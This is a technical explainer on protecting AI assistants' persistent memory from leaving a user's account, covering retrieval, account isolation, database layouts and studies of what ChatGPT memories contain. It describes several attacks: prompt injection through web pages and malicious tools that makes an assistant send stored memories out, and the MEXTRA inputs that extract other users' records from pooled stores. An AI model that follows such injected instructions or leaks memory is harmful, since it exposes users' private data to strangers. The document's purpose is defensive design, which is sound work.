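# Preventing exfiltration of persistent assistant memory: keeping retrieval inside the originating account and detecting bulk access

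## What assistant memory is and how it can leave an account

An AI assistant with persistent memory keeps information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. ChatGPT and Claude both offer this, and developers can add it to their own assistants with ready-made software. Memory saves people from having to explain their job, diet or half-finished project in every conversation. It also builds up a searchable record of each user, which other people may want to read. A secure system has to let the assistant use that record for its owner, keep everyone else out, and quickly detect when somebody reads it in bulk.

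The memory store is the database or set of files that holds the information, and a memory item is one record in it. The originating account is the user or organisation account whose conversations produced the item.

A language model almost never changes as people talk to it, although the word "memory" suggests that it does. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, separates three things that people tend to lump together: what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters; the context, which is the text the model receives for one answer; and whatever the application around the model keeps for later. The application keeps persistent memory and copies parts of it back into the context when they seem useful. A thief therefore doesn't need to extract facts from the trained model, because the records are in ordinary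 storage that software can search and that ordinary access control can, in principle, protect.

### From a conversation to a stored item

Products differ in how they write memory, but one published design shows the usual parts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that runs on each new pair of user message and assistant reply. A language model receives that pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and outputs candidate facts. For each candidate, the software looks up the ten most similar stored items. The language model then chooses whether to add the fact as a new item, update an existing item with the extra detail, delete an item that the new fact contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. If a user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, the system stores that, and the assistant doesn't suggest chicken when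 the same user asks about dinner weeks later.

According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its present memory system, ChatGPT's first version of memory, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes memory from many past chats together, so ChatGPT can now store a fact that nobody asked it to remember. The process also revises its earlier notes. For example, after the trip, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. A record that software makes from other records in this way is a derived item.

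One remark can therefore end up in several places, and protecting it means protecting every copy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records as places where traces of a single item can survive its deletion. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, tells users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, then to check the memory summary, their files and any connected apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory entries remain when a user deletes the conversation they came from.

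### Embeddings and the k nearest items

After a year of use, a memory store may hold far more than one answer needs, so the software has to select from it, usually by similarity of meaning. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answers, turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related texts get lists that are close together. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives a default size of 1,536 numbers for the company's small embedding model and 3,072 for its large one. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from the same point. OpenAI scales its embeddings so that each arrow has length 1, which reduces the calculation to multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

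Write *M* for the memory store, *x* for the current input, *e*(·) for the embedding of a text and sim for the similarity measure. Retrieval then selects

*R*(*x*, *M*) = { *m* ∈ *M* : sim(*e*(*x*), *e*(*m*)) is among the *k* highest }

Assistants can use measures other than cosine similarity to choose which records to retrieve. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examines two systems that retrieve the stored records most similar to a new question. A shopping assistant compares embeddings and takes the top three records, while an assistant for hospital records counts the character edits between the new question and each old one and takes the four closest.

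In an invented example, a user asks where to take her sister for dinner on Friday, and the embedding of that question is (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Memory item | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Sister is allergic to nuts | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Vegetarian, avoids dairy | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
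| Takes tablets for high blood pressure | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Is negotiating the lease of a shop | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 |
| Writes code in Python | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

With *k* = 2, only the nut allergy and the vegetarian diet enter the context. With *k* = 3, the blood pressure item is also included, although it has little to do with choosing a restaurant. Unless the developer adds a minimum score, the rule returns *k* items however poor the match, so with *k* = 2 even a question about the weather would retrieve two of these five items.

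The formula also has no term for the person asking. Suppose the software keeps every user's items in one store, and a stranger has saved a note about family dinners whose embedding is (0.8, 0.6). That note scores 1.00, ranks first and pushes the vegetarian diet out of the top two. To prevent this, the software has to restrict *M* to the items of the account that sent the request, or discard other accounts' items before they reach the context. Account isolation means storing and filtering memory so that a request can read only its own account's items.

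### Summaries, searches and notes files

Top-*k* retrieval is one way to bring memory into the context. Current products use three broader arrangements, sometimes together, which expose different amounts of memory.

One form of assistant memory is a summary that goes into every conversation. Claude's older memory feature, which a small number of organisations still use, writes a synthesis of the user's chats, refreshes it every 24 hours and supplies all of it to each new conversation outside a project, whatever the topic. Anthropic's newer version saves individual topics during the chat.

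Another is a search tool over past chats. When a Claude user on a paid plan asks what they discussed about a subject, the assistant runs a search, which appears as a step in the conversation, and gives an answer with links to the original chats. The tool adds nothing to the context until a search runs. But each search retrieves from the conversations themselves, which hold more detail than a summary, and a patient intruder can run many searches.

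The third arrangement, used by agents (assistants that carry out tasks with many steps), is plain notes files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a folder of its own notes for each code project on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes at the start of every session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar facility for developers who build their own agents. The model only outputs requests to view, create or change a file under a given directory, and the developer's application carries them out on storage that the developer controls. To keep customers' notes separate, the developer's code must map each user to the right directory and reject any path that leads out of it.

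### Tools and prompt injection

Assistant memory is harder to protect because assistants use tools as well as writing answers on a screen. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a calendar or an email service, that the application runs when the model requests them. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of four steps. The agent retrieves memory items similar to the current input; the model plans and outputs either a final answer or a tool call with its parameters; the application runs the tool; and the exchange goes into memory. Common software frameworks stop the loop after 5 to 20 tool calls per question.

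The input is the user's question in the first round of that loop and the tool's reply in every later round. Whoever runs the tool can therefore supply the text that selects memory items and receive the selected items as parameters of the next call.

Much of this traffic is legitimate. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to phrase a web search. Those details improve a restaurant search. An outgoing channel is any means by which an assistant can send data out, such as a web request, an email, a tool call or the address of an image that the user's browser will load.

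Prompt injection lets an attacker use such a channel against the user. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and doesn't reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's reply, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from the user. Memory can carry the attack into later sessions. Lin and colleagues describe attacks in which an assistant saves the planted text as a memory item during ordinary browsing, then retrieves it in another session days or weeks later, after the page is gone.

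### Five routes out of the account

The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) follows NIST, the US standards institute, in defining the term as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". For assistant memory, the boundary has to be the account, which is narrower than the system. If a provider's software shows Ana's notes to Ben, nothing has left the provider's machines, but Ben has seen notes that Ana never chose to share with him. Exfiltration here means moving memory to someone outside the originating account without its owner's authorisation, whether by attack or by accident. The examples in the table are invented.

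| Route | Example | Part of the system it passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval under the wrong account | A fault attaches Ben's request to Ana's account number. Ben asks for a birthday idea, and the answer mentions Ana's divorce. | The step that identifies the requester and filters the store |
| Another user querying a shared store | A clinic's staff share one assistant that reuses earlier questions as examples. A temporary worker gets it to repeat them and collects the names of colleagues' patients. | Retrieval, and the answer shown to the person asking |
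| The assistant, in the right account, induced to send items out | Ana asks for a summary of a web page. Hidden text on the page leads the assistant to put her home address into a request to a stranger's server. | The context and the outgoing channels |
| A stolen session or data export | Malware copies the login token from Ana's laptop. The thief opens her settings and downloads everything. | Login, and the account's own viewing and export functions |
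| Direct reading of the underlying storage | A contractor finds the password to a database backup and copies the file. | Databases, files and backups beneath the assistant |

Account isolation exists to stop retrieval under the wrong account. Lin and colleagues report experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with synthetic users, in which a pooled store returned one user's entries to another. Separate stores, a filter on ownership and an ownership check on the assembled context each blocked the leak. But a memory system usually has several ways of reading the same item, and each one needs the check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines a service in which several groups of agents work for one customer organisation. When an agent requested an item by its identification number, the service checked only that the item belonged to the same organisation, so an agent with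 low privileges could read items from a group unrelated to its work. Search did apply a filter between groups, but about 44 per cent of attempts across groups still returned the item. A fix in May 2026 closed the gap in reading by identification number, and all 36 repeat attempts then failed.

Filtering by account does not protect records when several people share one store by design. The hospital and shopping assistants in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* each had a memory of 200 earlier records. Using 30 automatically generated inputs, an attacker who could only type questions recovered 50 different past queries from the hospital assistant and 26 from the shopping one. Each input can extract at most *k* records, so the attacker needs many varied inputs. Every request in this extraction attack is one the attacker is allowed to make. Giving each user a separate store would end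 the attack, but it would also remove the shared experience for which the developers pooled the records.

Even when accounts are perfectly separated, a malicious tool can still extract memories. Gao and colleagues accept that isolation stops an outsider who queries the assistant from another account, and then test an attack by a malicious tool that the victim's own assistant calls. The retrieval runs in the right account, so the filter correctly lets the items through, and the assistant passes them to the tool. In their simulations, this recovered 80 per cent of the stored records when the attacker had unlimited opportunities, and 47 per cent when users triggered the tool only 20 times. A control on outgoing channels could stop that transfer, but it would have missed the leak from Ben's birthday question, which was an ordinary reply in a chat window.

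Someone who steals a valid session can read the account's memory without a faulty filter or a planted instruction, because the service treats them as the owner. Exports make this quicker. Anthropic, for example, includes all memory data in its exports, and on its team and enterprise plans the data stays in the export even when memory is switched off. Services can reduce the risk with a stronger login, a second confirmation before an export, or an alarm when a session suddenly reads all of the account's memory.

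Someone who copies the database or its backup bypasses all of these controls, because the code that checks the account never runs. Encrypting the stored data protects against a stolen disk or file, provided the key was not stored with it. Anthropic encrypts memory entries this way. But a service that decrypts items to answer its users will also decrypt them for a misdirected request, a manipulated assistant or someone who has stolen Ana's session.

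Five views on where protection belongs follow from this, and a service can adopt several at once. The first is to protect the account, so that a request can read only the items of the account it is authenticated for. The second is to protect each item. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) states the rule that an item may enter the context only if everyone now present belongs to the audience recorded with it, because one user may take part in both private and group conversations. The third is to limit what an assistant can send, and to whom, once it has private items in its context. The fourth is to monitor the volume of reading and raise an alarm or slow the reader down at bulk access, because theft by valid requests is noticeable mainly from the number of requests. The fifth is for the provider to keep fewer items, for less time, and encrypt what is left.

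## What memory stores hold about people and companies

The damage from these leaks depends on what the assistant had stored. Providers don't publish samples of their users' memories, so researchers ask people to download their own data and donate it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 ChatGPT memory items this way for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*.

### The study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories

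The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third were from the United States and most of the rest from Europe, and 58 were men. ChatGPT wrote its saved memories through an internal tool, and the exported histories include that tool's confirmation messages. The researchers searched for these messages to match each memory to the user message just before it. They found memories for 65 of the 80 people.

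Press reports such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) have repeated three figures from the study: ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked, 28 per cent contained personal data, and 52 per cent contained psychological information. All three figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

To get the 96 per cent figure, they searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found a request before only 84 entries. The trigger words they list are English, while 30 of the 65 people mainly wrote in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It probably didn't miss many, because Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a request before only 4.6 per cent of 7,051 memory records from users in India,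 Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a similar search with trigger words in four languages and an allowance for misspellings. These low rates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", although OpenAI's main help page allows for both requested and unrequested memories.

The figure of 28 per cent for personal data is less certain. It comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the researchers asked to label each entry using the definitions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model also marked 7 per cent as specially protected data, such as data about health, religion or political opinion. Two researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, and the model agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. The legal definition is arguably much wider than this count, since it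 covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include a note that the owner of a named account likes short answers.

For assessing theft, counting by person is more useful than counting by entry, because someone who gets into an account can take every entry in it. Among people with stored memories, 91 per cent had at least one entry with personal data, 54 per cent had at least one in the specially protected categories, and 35 per cent had at least one about health.

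Most psychological entries are less intimate than the term suggests. Of the entries that GPT-4o marked as mentioning a mental state, 73 per cent recorded a desire, a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14 per cent recorded an emotion. But some entries are very private, such as one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. GPT-4o's labels are more reliable for this category, with 93 per cent agreement between the model and the researchers.

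Most entries stay close to what the user wrote. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14 per cent as logical inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group came from uploaded files that the rating model didn't have access to. Others were guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The history used in this check included earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could count as support for another.

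### Health, family and other people

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a bigger but rougher count, using GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users. The analysis took a few hours, and Garimella warns that the results may contain errors. About 65 per cent of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appeared in 14.6 per cent, jobs and employers in 5.8 per cent, and family details in 3.7 per cent. Another 23 memories were medical records, some with drug names and doses.

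More than a quarter of the users had memories, 703 in total, that identified someone else, such as a child, spouse, colleague or former partner. These people have no say in what the assistant keeps, and if the store leaks, they may never find out that they were in it.

Zaman and Hoque, whose 766 users are apparently the same donors, report health disclosures in 41 per cent of memory records. That figure is too high to take at face value, because most of those records held only an age, a gender or an occupation. The model that identified the disclosures also gave 82 per cent of all records the lowest risk score, which it was told to use only for text with no personal health data or only a general question. Records about symptoms, stigmatised conditions, named clinics or doctors, and direct patient identifiers make up about 7 per cent of the total.

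All these counts cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. OpenAI has since made its background summary of many chats the default, and Zaman and Hoque report that data exports no longer seem to include memory entries, so outsiders can't repeat the counts in the same way. OpenAI also says that the memory summary it shows users may leave out details.

An experiment by Dash and colleagues suggests what broader collection does. They had smaller, openly available models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on about 13,600 of the donated messages. ChatGPT had saved nothing from most of these. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent, and the new entries held a good deal that was missing from ChatGPT's own. The researchers had excluded messages that contained nothing sensitive and from which ChatGPT had saved no memory, so the share would probably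 be lower across whole histories.

### How scattered remarks add up

A memory store can be more sensitive than any single chat behind it, because it combines remarks the user made months apart and for unrelated reasons. In a hypothetical example, Ruth asks her assistant for help four times in a year.

| Month | What Ruth asks for | Whom the remark fits |
|---|---|---|
| January | A quiz on acids for the class she teaches | Any chemistry teacher |
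| March | Sunday trains from Norbridge, where she lives | 30,000 residents |
| June | Sweets with 15 grams of fast sugar, to carry on long runs | Many runners |
| September | Tape to hold the sensor on her arm while she coaches at the swimming club | Any swimming coach with a wearable sensor |

Norbridge has six chemistry teachers, all named on their schools' websites. The swimming club's website names its coaches, and only Ruth is on both lists. People who take insulin often carry about 15 grams of fast sugar in case their blood sugar drops, and many wear a glucose sensor on the upper arm. Some healthy athletes do both, so diabetes is only a good guess. An assistant that condenses the four chats might still save "Chemistry teacher and swimming coach in Norbridge, manages diabetes". That would record the guess as a fact, and the item may remain after Ruth deletes the September chat.

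The summary also makes the information easier to steal, because it puts all four remarks in one derived item that a single retrieval can return. The remarks have little in common, so if they were stored only as separate items, a question about acids would probably retrieve the quiz and not the sensor. An intruder would need several well-aimed questions to collect all four.

Zaman and Hoque describe a record from a real memory store that combined a user's age, work on a family farm and attendance at a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression (they changed identifying details before publishing it). They also found passing complaints, such as a cough with an evening fever, saved as if they were lasting conditions.

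Garimella had GPT-5 rate the re-identification risk from the complete memory lists of the 577 users with at least three memories. It rated the risk as medium for 83 per cent of them and high for 13 people, typically because their lists gave a name with an address or phone number, or a name with an employer, occupation and city. These ratings are the model's estimates, and Garimella doesn't report trying to re-identify anyone.

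A language model can still infer some personal details from a chat history after explicit self-descriptions are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people and deleted every message that a language model had flagged as an explicit self-description, such as a mention of being a single mother. They then asked an openly available model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5 per cent of a history contained most of what the model needed to infer country and gender.

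It also made consistent errors. It mistook half of the women for men, largely because it associated technical subjects with men, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. The experiment used chats rather than memory items, so its results apply most directly to assistants that search past conversations or summarise them in the background. Someone who stole a chat history could draw the same inferences, right or wrong, even if the assistant had never stored them.

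### Source code, clients and credentials

The donated histories came from individual ChatGPT users. The public evidence on workplace stores is mostly vendors' descriptions of their own products, which list the kinds of information stored but not how much of each.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced in August 2026 that the company's chat assistant and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, would share one memory. Its examples of what that memory can hold include a user's priorities for the quarter, the status of projects, how a manager likes updates written and how a team defines its metrics. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, can recall details such as work goals and recurring tasks.

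Microsoft has also planned a broader memory for Copilot. According to a company notice reposted in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), Copilot will remember highlights from users' emails, chats and meetings and store them in their mailboxes, and the feature will be on by default. An employee's store could then contain what colleagues and clients said, as well as what the employee typed to the assistant.

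A short note can be enough to disclose a confidential matter. If a lawyer's AI assistant has stored a note that she is comparing merger terms for two named companies, a thief who reads it learns about the merger without opening any documents. Similarly, a coding agent's notes on how a program works, or on a bug the team hasn't fixed, could help an attacker who never sees the source code.

Garimella found two credentials in 12,112 ChatGPT memories: a database username and password from a student's homework, and an access token for an analytics account. The users had typed them in to get help, and ChatGPT saved them. That rate is very low, but none of these studies covers coding agents' notes, where it could be quite different. Even one working password may give access to a database much larger than the memory store it came from.

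Vendors' restrictions on memory suggest they take the risk seriously. OpenAI turns its newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces, and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or with public-sector or custom retention agreements. The security company Tenable sells a product that lists ChatGPT memories, including projects and goals, for a customer's security staff. Its documentation has no figures on what those staff find.

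### What four assistants save by default

Microsoft says the setting that permits memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot is on unless an administrator changes it, and that Copilot then saves key information from chats automatically. Copilot should ignore one-off tasks, and Microsoft's example is a request for a piece of Python code. A separate update, which Microsoft scheduled for general release between mid-September and late October 2026, also lets Copilot use chat history to personalise its answers.

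Google says Gemini also remembers details and preferences from past chats by default. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. Users choose separately whether to turn on Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. In March 2026, Google offered it only on personal accounts. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* points out that declining it doesn't turn off the memory of past chats. Google's *Make the switch* invites users to upload their whole chat history from other assistants, so a Gemini account may hold years of conversations that took place elsewhere.

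In September 2025, BGR reported that ChatGPT's memory was on by default outside the EU. Depending on the plan and region, it can now draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. In January 2026, OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The specially protected data that Dash and colleagues found suggests that this training was unreliable. OpenAI now warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Users may not notice when this happens, since Zaman and Hoque didn't always get the "memory updated" message when ChatGPT saved something in their tests.

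Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off for organisations on team and enterprise plans. It saves the user's role, projects, working style and the people and places in their life. Of the four, Anthropic has the strictest stated limits on sensitive subjects. Unless the user opts in, Claude doesn't store information on topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics, and it never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. No independent count of Claude's memories exists to compare with the ChatGPT studies.

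Even if the exclusions work as Anthropic describes, they apply to memory items and not to the chats, which Claude can search by default on paid plans. A filter for sensitive topics could also miss Ruth's diabetes, since she only asked about sweets and tape.

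## The case for separating memory by account

Some of what an assistant saves will be private however carefully the provider filters it, so it matters who can reach it. Separating memory by account means that a request from one account must not be able to retrieve another account's items. The model then can't reveal those items, however the request is worded or the model responds to it, because the software never gives the model access to them.

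Separating memory by account replaces the whole store *M* in the earlier retrieval formula with *M*ₐ, the items whose originating account is *a*. This protects other accounts only if the software has the right value of *a* and every route to the store applies the restriction. Even then, a malicious tool can collect items through the owner's assistant, and the owner may retrieve a private item in front of other people.

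### What a pooled store gives away

The best evidence for isolation is MEXTRA, the extraction attack described earlier. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* demonstrates it on the pooled stores of a hospital assistant and a shopping assistant. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the assistant is for.

Each input has two parts. The first asks for the earlier queries that the software has just retrieved as examples, which sit in the context among long instructions and tool descriptions. The second asks the assistant to return them in a form it can already produce. The second part matters most for the shopping assistant, which can only search and click, so it has to output the stolen text through one of those actions. Without the second part, the number of stolen queries fell from 26 to 6 for the shopping assistant and from 50 to 36 for the hospital one.

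Given 30 such inputs written by GPT-4, the hospital assistant retrieved 55 different records and revealed 50, while the shopping assistant retrieved 27 and revealed 26. The assistants revealed nearly every record they retrieved, so the only real limit on the theft was which records they retrieved. Both ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may refuse such requests more often. If retrieval were isolated by account, other users' records would be safe whether or not the model refused.

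The researchers also varied the size of the memory and the similarity measure. Each figure below is the number of queries that 30 inputs extracted.

| Assistant and similarity measure | 50 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, character edits (its original measure) | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| Hospital, embeddings | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Shopping, character edits | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| Shopping, embeddings (its original measure) | 18 | 26 | 34 |

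The same attack extracts more records from a larger store, but a smaller share of them. It extracted 62 per cent of the hospital assistant's records when the store held 50, and 12 per cent when it held 500. At every size, retrieval by edit distance leaked more records than retrieval by embedding similarity. Raising *k*, the number of records retrieved per query, from 1 to 5 also increased the number leaked, although the shopping assistant had trouble outputting all the retrieved records once *k* reached 4.

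Attackers can also get more records by sending more inputs and by knowing how the assistant searches its memory. The number of records obtained was still growing when the researchers stopped at 50 inputs. If attackers know that the assistant compares embeddings, they can add words for different kinds of product to each input. With 50 inputs, this raised the number of different records that the shopping assistant retrieved from 35 to 84, although it revealed fewer of them in full.

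A developer could therefore slow the attack by lowering *k* or changing the similarity measure, but the attacker could compensate by sending more inputs. In the paper's limitations section, the researchers write that the assistants they tested did not separate users or sessions, and that separating them would limit what an attacker could reach. They didn't test this, but it follows almost by definition, because an attacker who can retrieve only from *M*ₐ gets back their own questions. The experiments by Mudgal and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which separation stopped leaks between synthetic users, also support this.

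Separate stores would also keep users from benefiting from one another's experience, but *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by Alibaba's MAI Team on an agent for mobile phones, describes a compromise. The system keeps profiles, preferences and personal facts private to each user, and shares only reusable lessons from past tasks, after a step that reduces personal details. The report states that this step doesn't guarantee anonymity. This approach still seems much better than sharing the raw questions, since an example of how to query a patient database doesn't need a real patient's name.

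### Where the account identifier comes from

A filter on accounts is only as good as the account number it receives. A sound design handles that number in five steps.

1. When Ana signs in, the service checks her credentials and gives her browser a session token, which the server can match to her account.
2. With each message, the server looks up the token and finds the account number. If it can't, it refuses access to memory. This is called failing closed: refusing whenever the software can't establish identity or permission.
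3. The application adds the account number to every memory operation. The model may choose what to search for, but it has no way to choose whose memory to search.
4. When the application saves an item, it records the account number as a required field. A derived item gets the same owner as the items it came from.
5. The database applies the account condition to every read, change and deletion.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If a developer gives the model a search tool that takes a query and a user number, the model fills in the user number, and anything in the context can influence what it writes, including a message from Ben that claims to be from Ana. If the model then writes Ana's number, the database will return Ana's memories to Ben, even though its filter is working correctly.

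*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory requests that works with several storage products. Every request must include an agent identifier, but the user identifier is optional. The software's main storage adapter filters every search by agent. Munirathinam points out that a caller with the right agent identifier can still extract everything that agent has stored. If an application serves all its customers through one agent and omits the user identifier, their memories are again pooled in one store.

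The memory service may also rely on other software to check the user first. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, the memory system checks the credentials of services and administrators, but relies on trusted upstream services to control access for individual users. That can work if nothing else can connect to the memory system. For deployments with many users, *Qwen-Planner-Agent* recommends that the memory system also verify the caller, the owner of the requested item and the permitted operation, and deny everything not explicitly allowed.

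Instructing the model never to reveal other users' data is no substitute for separating memory by account. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies to agent defences three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972: nobody should be able to bypass the check, nobody should be able to tamper with it, and it should be simple enough to verify. A condition in the database can meet all three if every request goes through it, but a rule in the prompt fails them all because the model reads it alongside the hostile text and may not follow it.

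Training the model to resist manipulation doesn't remove the need for separation either. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a smart-home assistant that put a guest's message and the owner's request into the same context. They had protected the model with SecAlign, a training method against prompt injection, but found that the guest's message could still feasibly get the front door opened. They give no success rate for this case, but conclude that a system has to keep different users' contexts apart.

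### Four ways to lay out the store

A service can give each account its own database, give each account its own namespace in a shared database, or keep everyone's items in one table and filter the rows by account. A namespace is a named section that a search must specify. An index is a structure that helps the database find similar embeddings quickly.

Row-level security filters a shared table inside the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator can write a policy that limits each connection to the rows of the account currently set for it. If a programmer later forgets to filter a query by account, the database still applies the policy.

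| Layout | Strength | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate database or file for each account | Very strong: a query has no other account's items to return, and each account can have its own encryption key | Many databases to open, upgrade and back up | Opening the wrong database, or using one password for all of them |
| A separate index or namespace for each account | Strong, if the server chooses the namespace | Some overhead for each account, which adds up with millions of small accounts | Taking the namespace from the request, or searching everything when the request names none |
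| One table with row-level security | Strong against forgotten conditions | More setup, and possibly poor search results if the filter runs late | Connecting as a database user that the policy doesn't bind |
| One table with filters in the application's code | As weak as the weakest query | Cheap to build and run | Leaving the condition out of one query among hundreds |

Row-level security can fail in two ways. PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from its policies by default, and always exempts superusers, so an application that connects as either gets no protection. Applications also reuse database connections to save time. If the code sets Ana's account on a connection and doesn't reset it, Ben's request may use the same connection and run under Ana's account.

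The extra memory that separate indexes need depends on how much data the accounts share. *Curator* (2024), a paper on databases that serve many customers, gives an example in which five customers can read each item. Separate indexes then need five copies of each embedding and 50 links to neighbouring items, instead of the 10 links that one index would need. A shared index with a list of permitted readers for each item uses much less memory. That example fits company documents better than personal memory, where nearly every item has one owner and would need only one copy.

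The choice of memory software can rule out some of these layouts. According to Munirathinam, Mem0 organises its records by user, Letta by agent and Cognee by dataset. He ran the same 16 tests on five storage products. Letta and Cognee could not run the test that stores and recalls items by user, because neither has a separate field for users. The results list this test as skipped, which a hurried developer could mistake for a pass. To separate customers, a developer would have to give each customer a separate agent in Letta or a separate dataset in Cognee.

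For a consumer assistant, the best default is probably a namespace for each account, with the server choosing the namespace. Separate databases make more sense for a hospital or a law firm, where there are fewer accounts and a leak does more harm.

### Filtering before or after ranking

In a shared store, it matters whether the software removes other accounts' items before or after it ranks items by similarity.

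Suppose a store holds 100,000 items, of which 500 are Ana's. She asks where to take her sister for dinner, and the assistant needs five items to give a good answer. The software ranks the whole store, keeps the top 20 items, and then filters out those from other accounts. Many people save notes about family dinners, so 19 of the 20 belong to others, and only the sister's nut allergy is left. Ana's note that she is a vegetarian ranked 31st, so the assistant never receives it and recommends a steakhouse. If the software filters first, it ranks only Ana's 500 items, and the vegetarian note comes second.

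Ana was lucky to get even one item. If her items were scattered at random through the ranking, the top 20 would contain 20 × 500/100,000 = 0.1 of them on average, and she would get none of them for about nine questions in ten. To get *k* of her items on average, the software has to fetch *k* divided by her account's share of the store. For five items, that is 5/0.005 = 1,000 candidates, and Ana would still get fewer than five about 44 per cent of the time.

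The problem also grows with the service. In a trial with ten users, each owns about a tenth of the store, and late filtering works tolerably well. As more people join, each person's share shrinks, and the assistant seems to become forgetful even though its code hasn't changed.

Munirathinam ran into this problem while testing memorywire on two standard tests of long-term memory. The sqlite-vec storage code picked the top *k* items before filtering by agent, so searches returned nothing when items from other test questions filled the top places. He gave each question its own database file, and the average score rose from 0.286 to 0.417 on one test and from 0.018 to 0.150 on the other. The samples had only 12 and 10 questions, so the exact gains mean little, but empty results are expected when filtering comes after the top *k* are picked. He changed only the testing code, and the storage code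 kept its original order.

Late filtering is also less secure. Other people's items are already in the application's working memory when the filter runs, so a filtering error can send them to the model. Even a filter that works can reveal information about other accounts. If Ana knows that one of her notes closely matches a question, and the note is missing from the results, other accounts must hold many items that match even better. By trying different questions, she could learn which subjects other users store a lot about, without seeing their text.

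### The cost in speed and accuracy

Filtering first can conflict with fast vector search. Comparing a question with every item takes too long when there are millions of them, so databases use approximate indexes. A graph index links each item to similar ones, and a search follows the links towards the question. A cluster index groups similar items and searches only the groups closest to the question. Researchers measure accuracy as recall, the share of the true *k* nearest items that the search finds. A strict filter lowers recall in a graph because it excludes most of an item's neighbours, and the search may stop before it reaches an allowed item.

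*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) tested filtered search in FAISS, Milvus and pgvector, which adds vector search to PostgreSQL. The tests used embeddings of film summaries and up to 2.6 million reviews, with filters that let through between 50 and 0.03 per cent of items. Recall generally fell as the filters became stricter, whether the system filtered early or late. Milvus maintained recall best because it switches to exact comparison when few items qualify. Cluster indexes often did better than graph indexes with strict filters, although graph indexes usually do better without a filter.

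pgvector often applied the filter after an approximate search, even when comparing every qualifying item would have found all the right results in about the same time. A row-level security policy could therefore keep Ben's items away from Ana but still return too few of her own.
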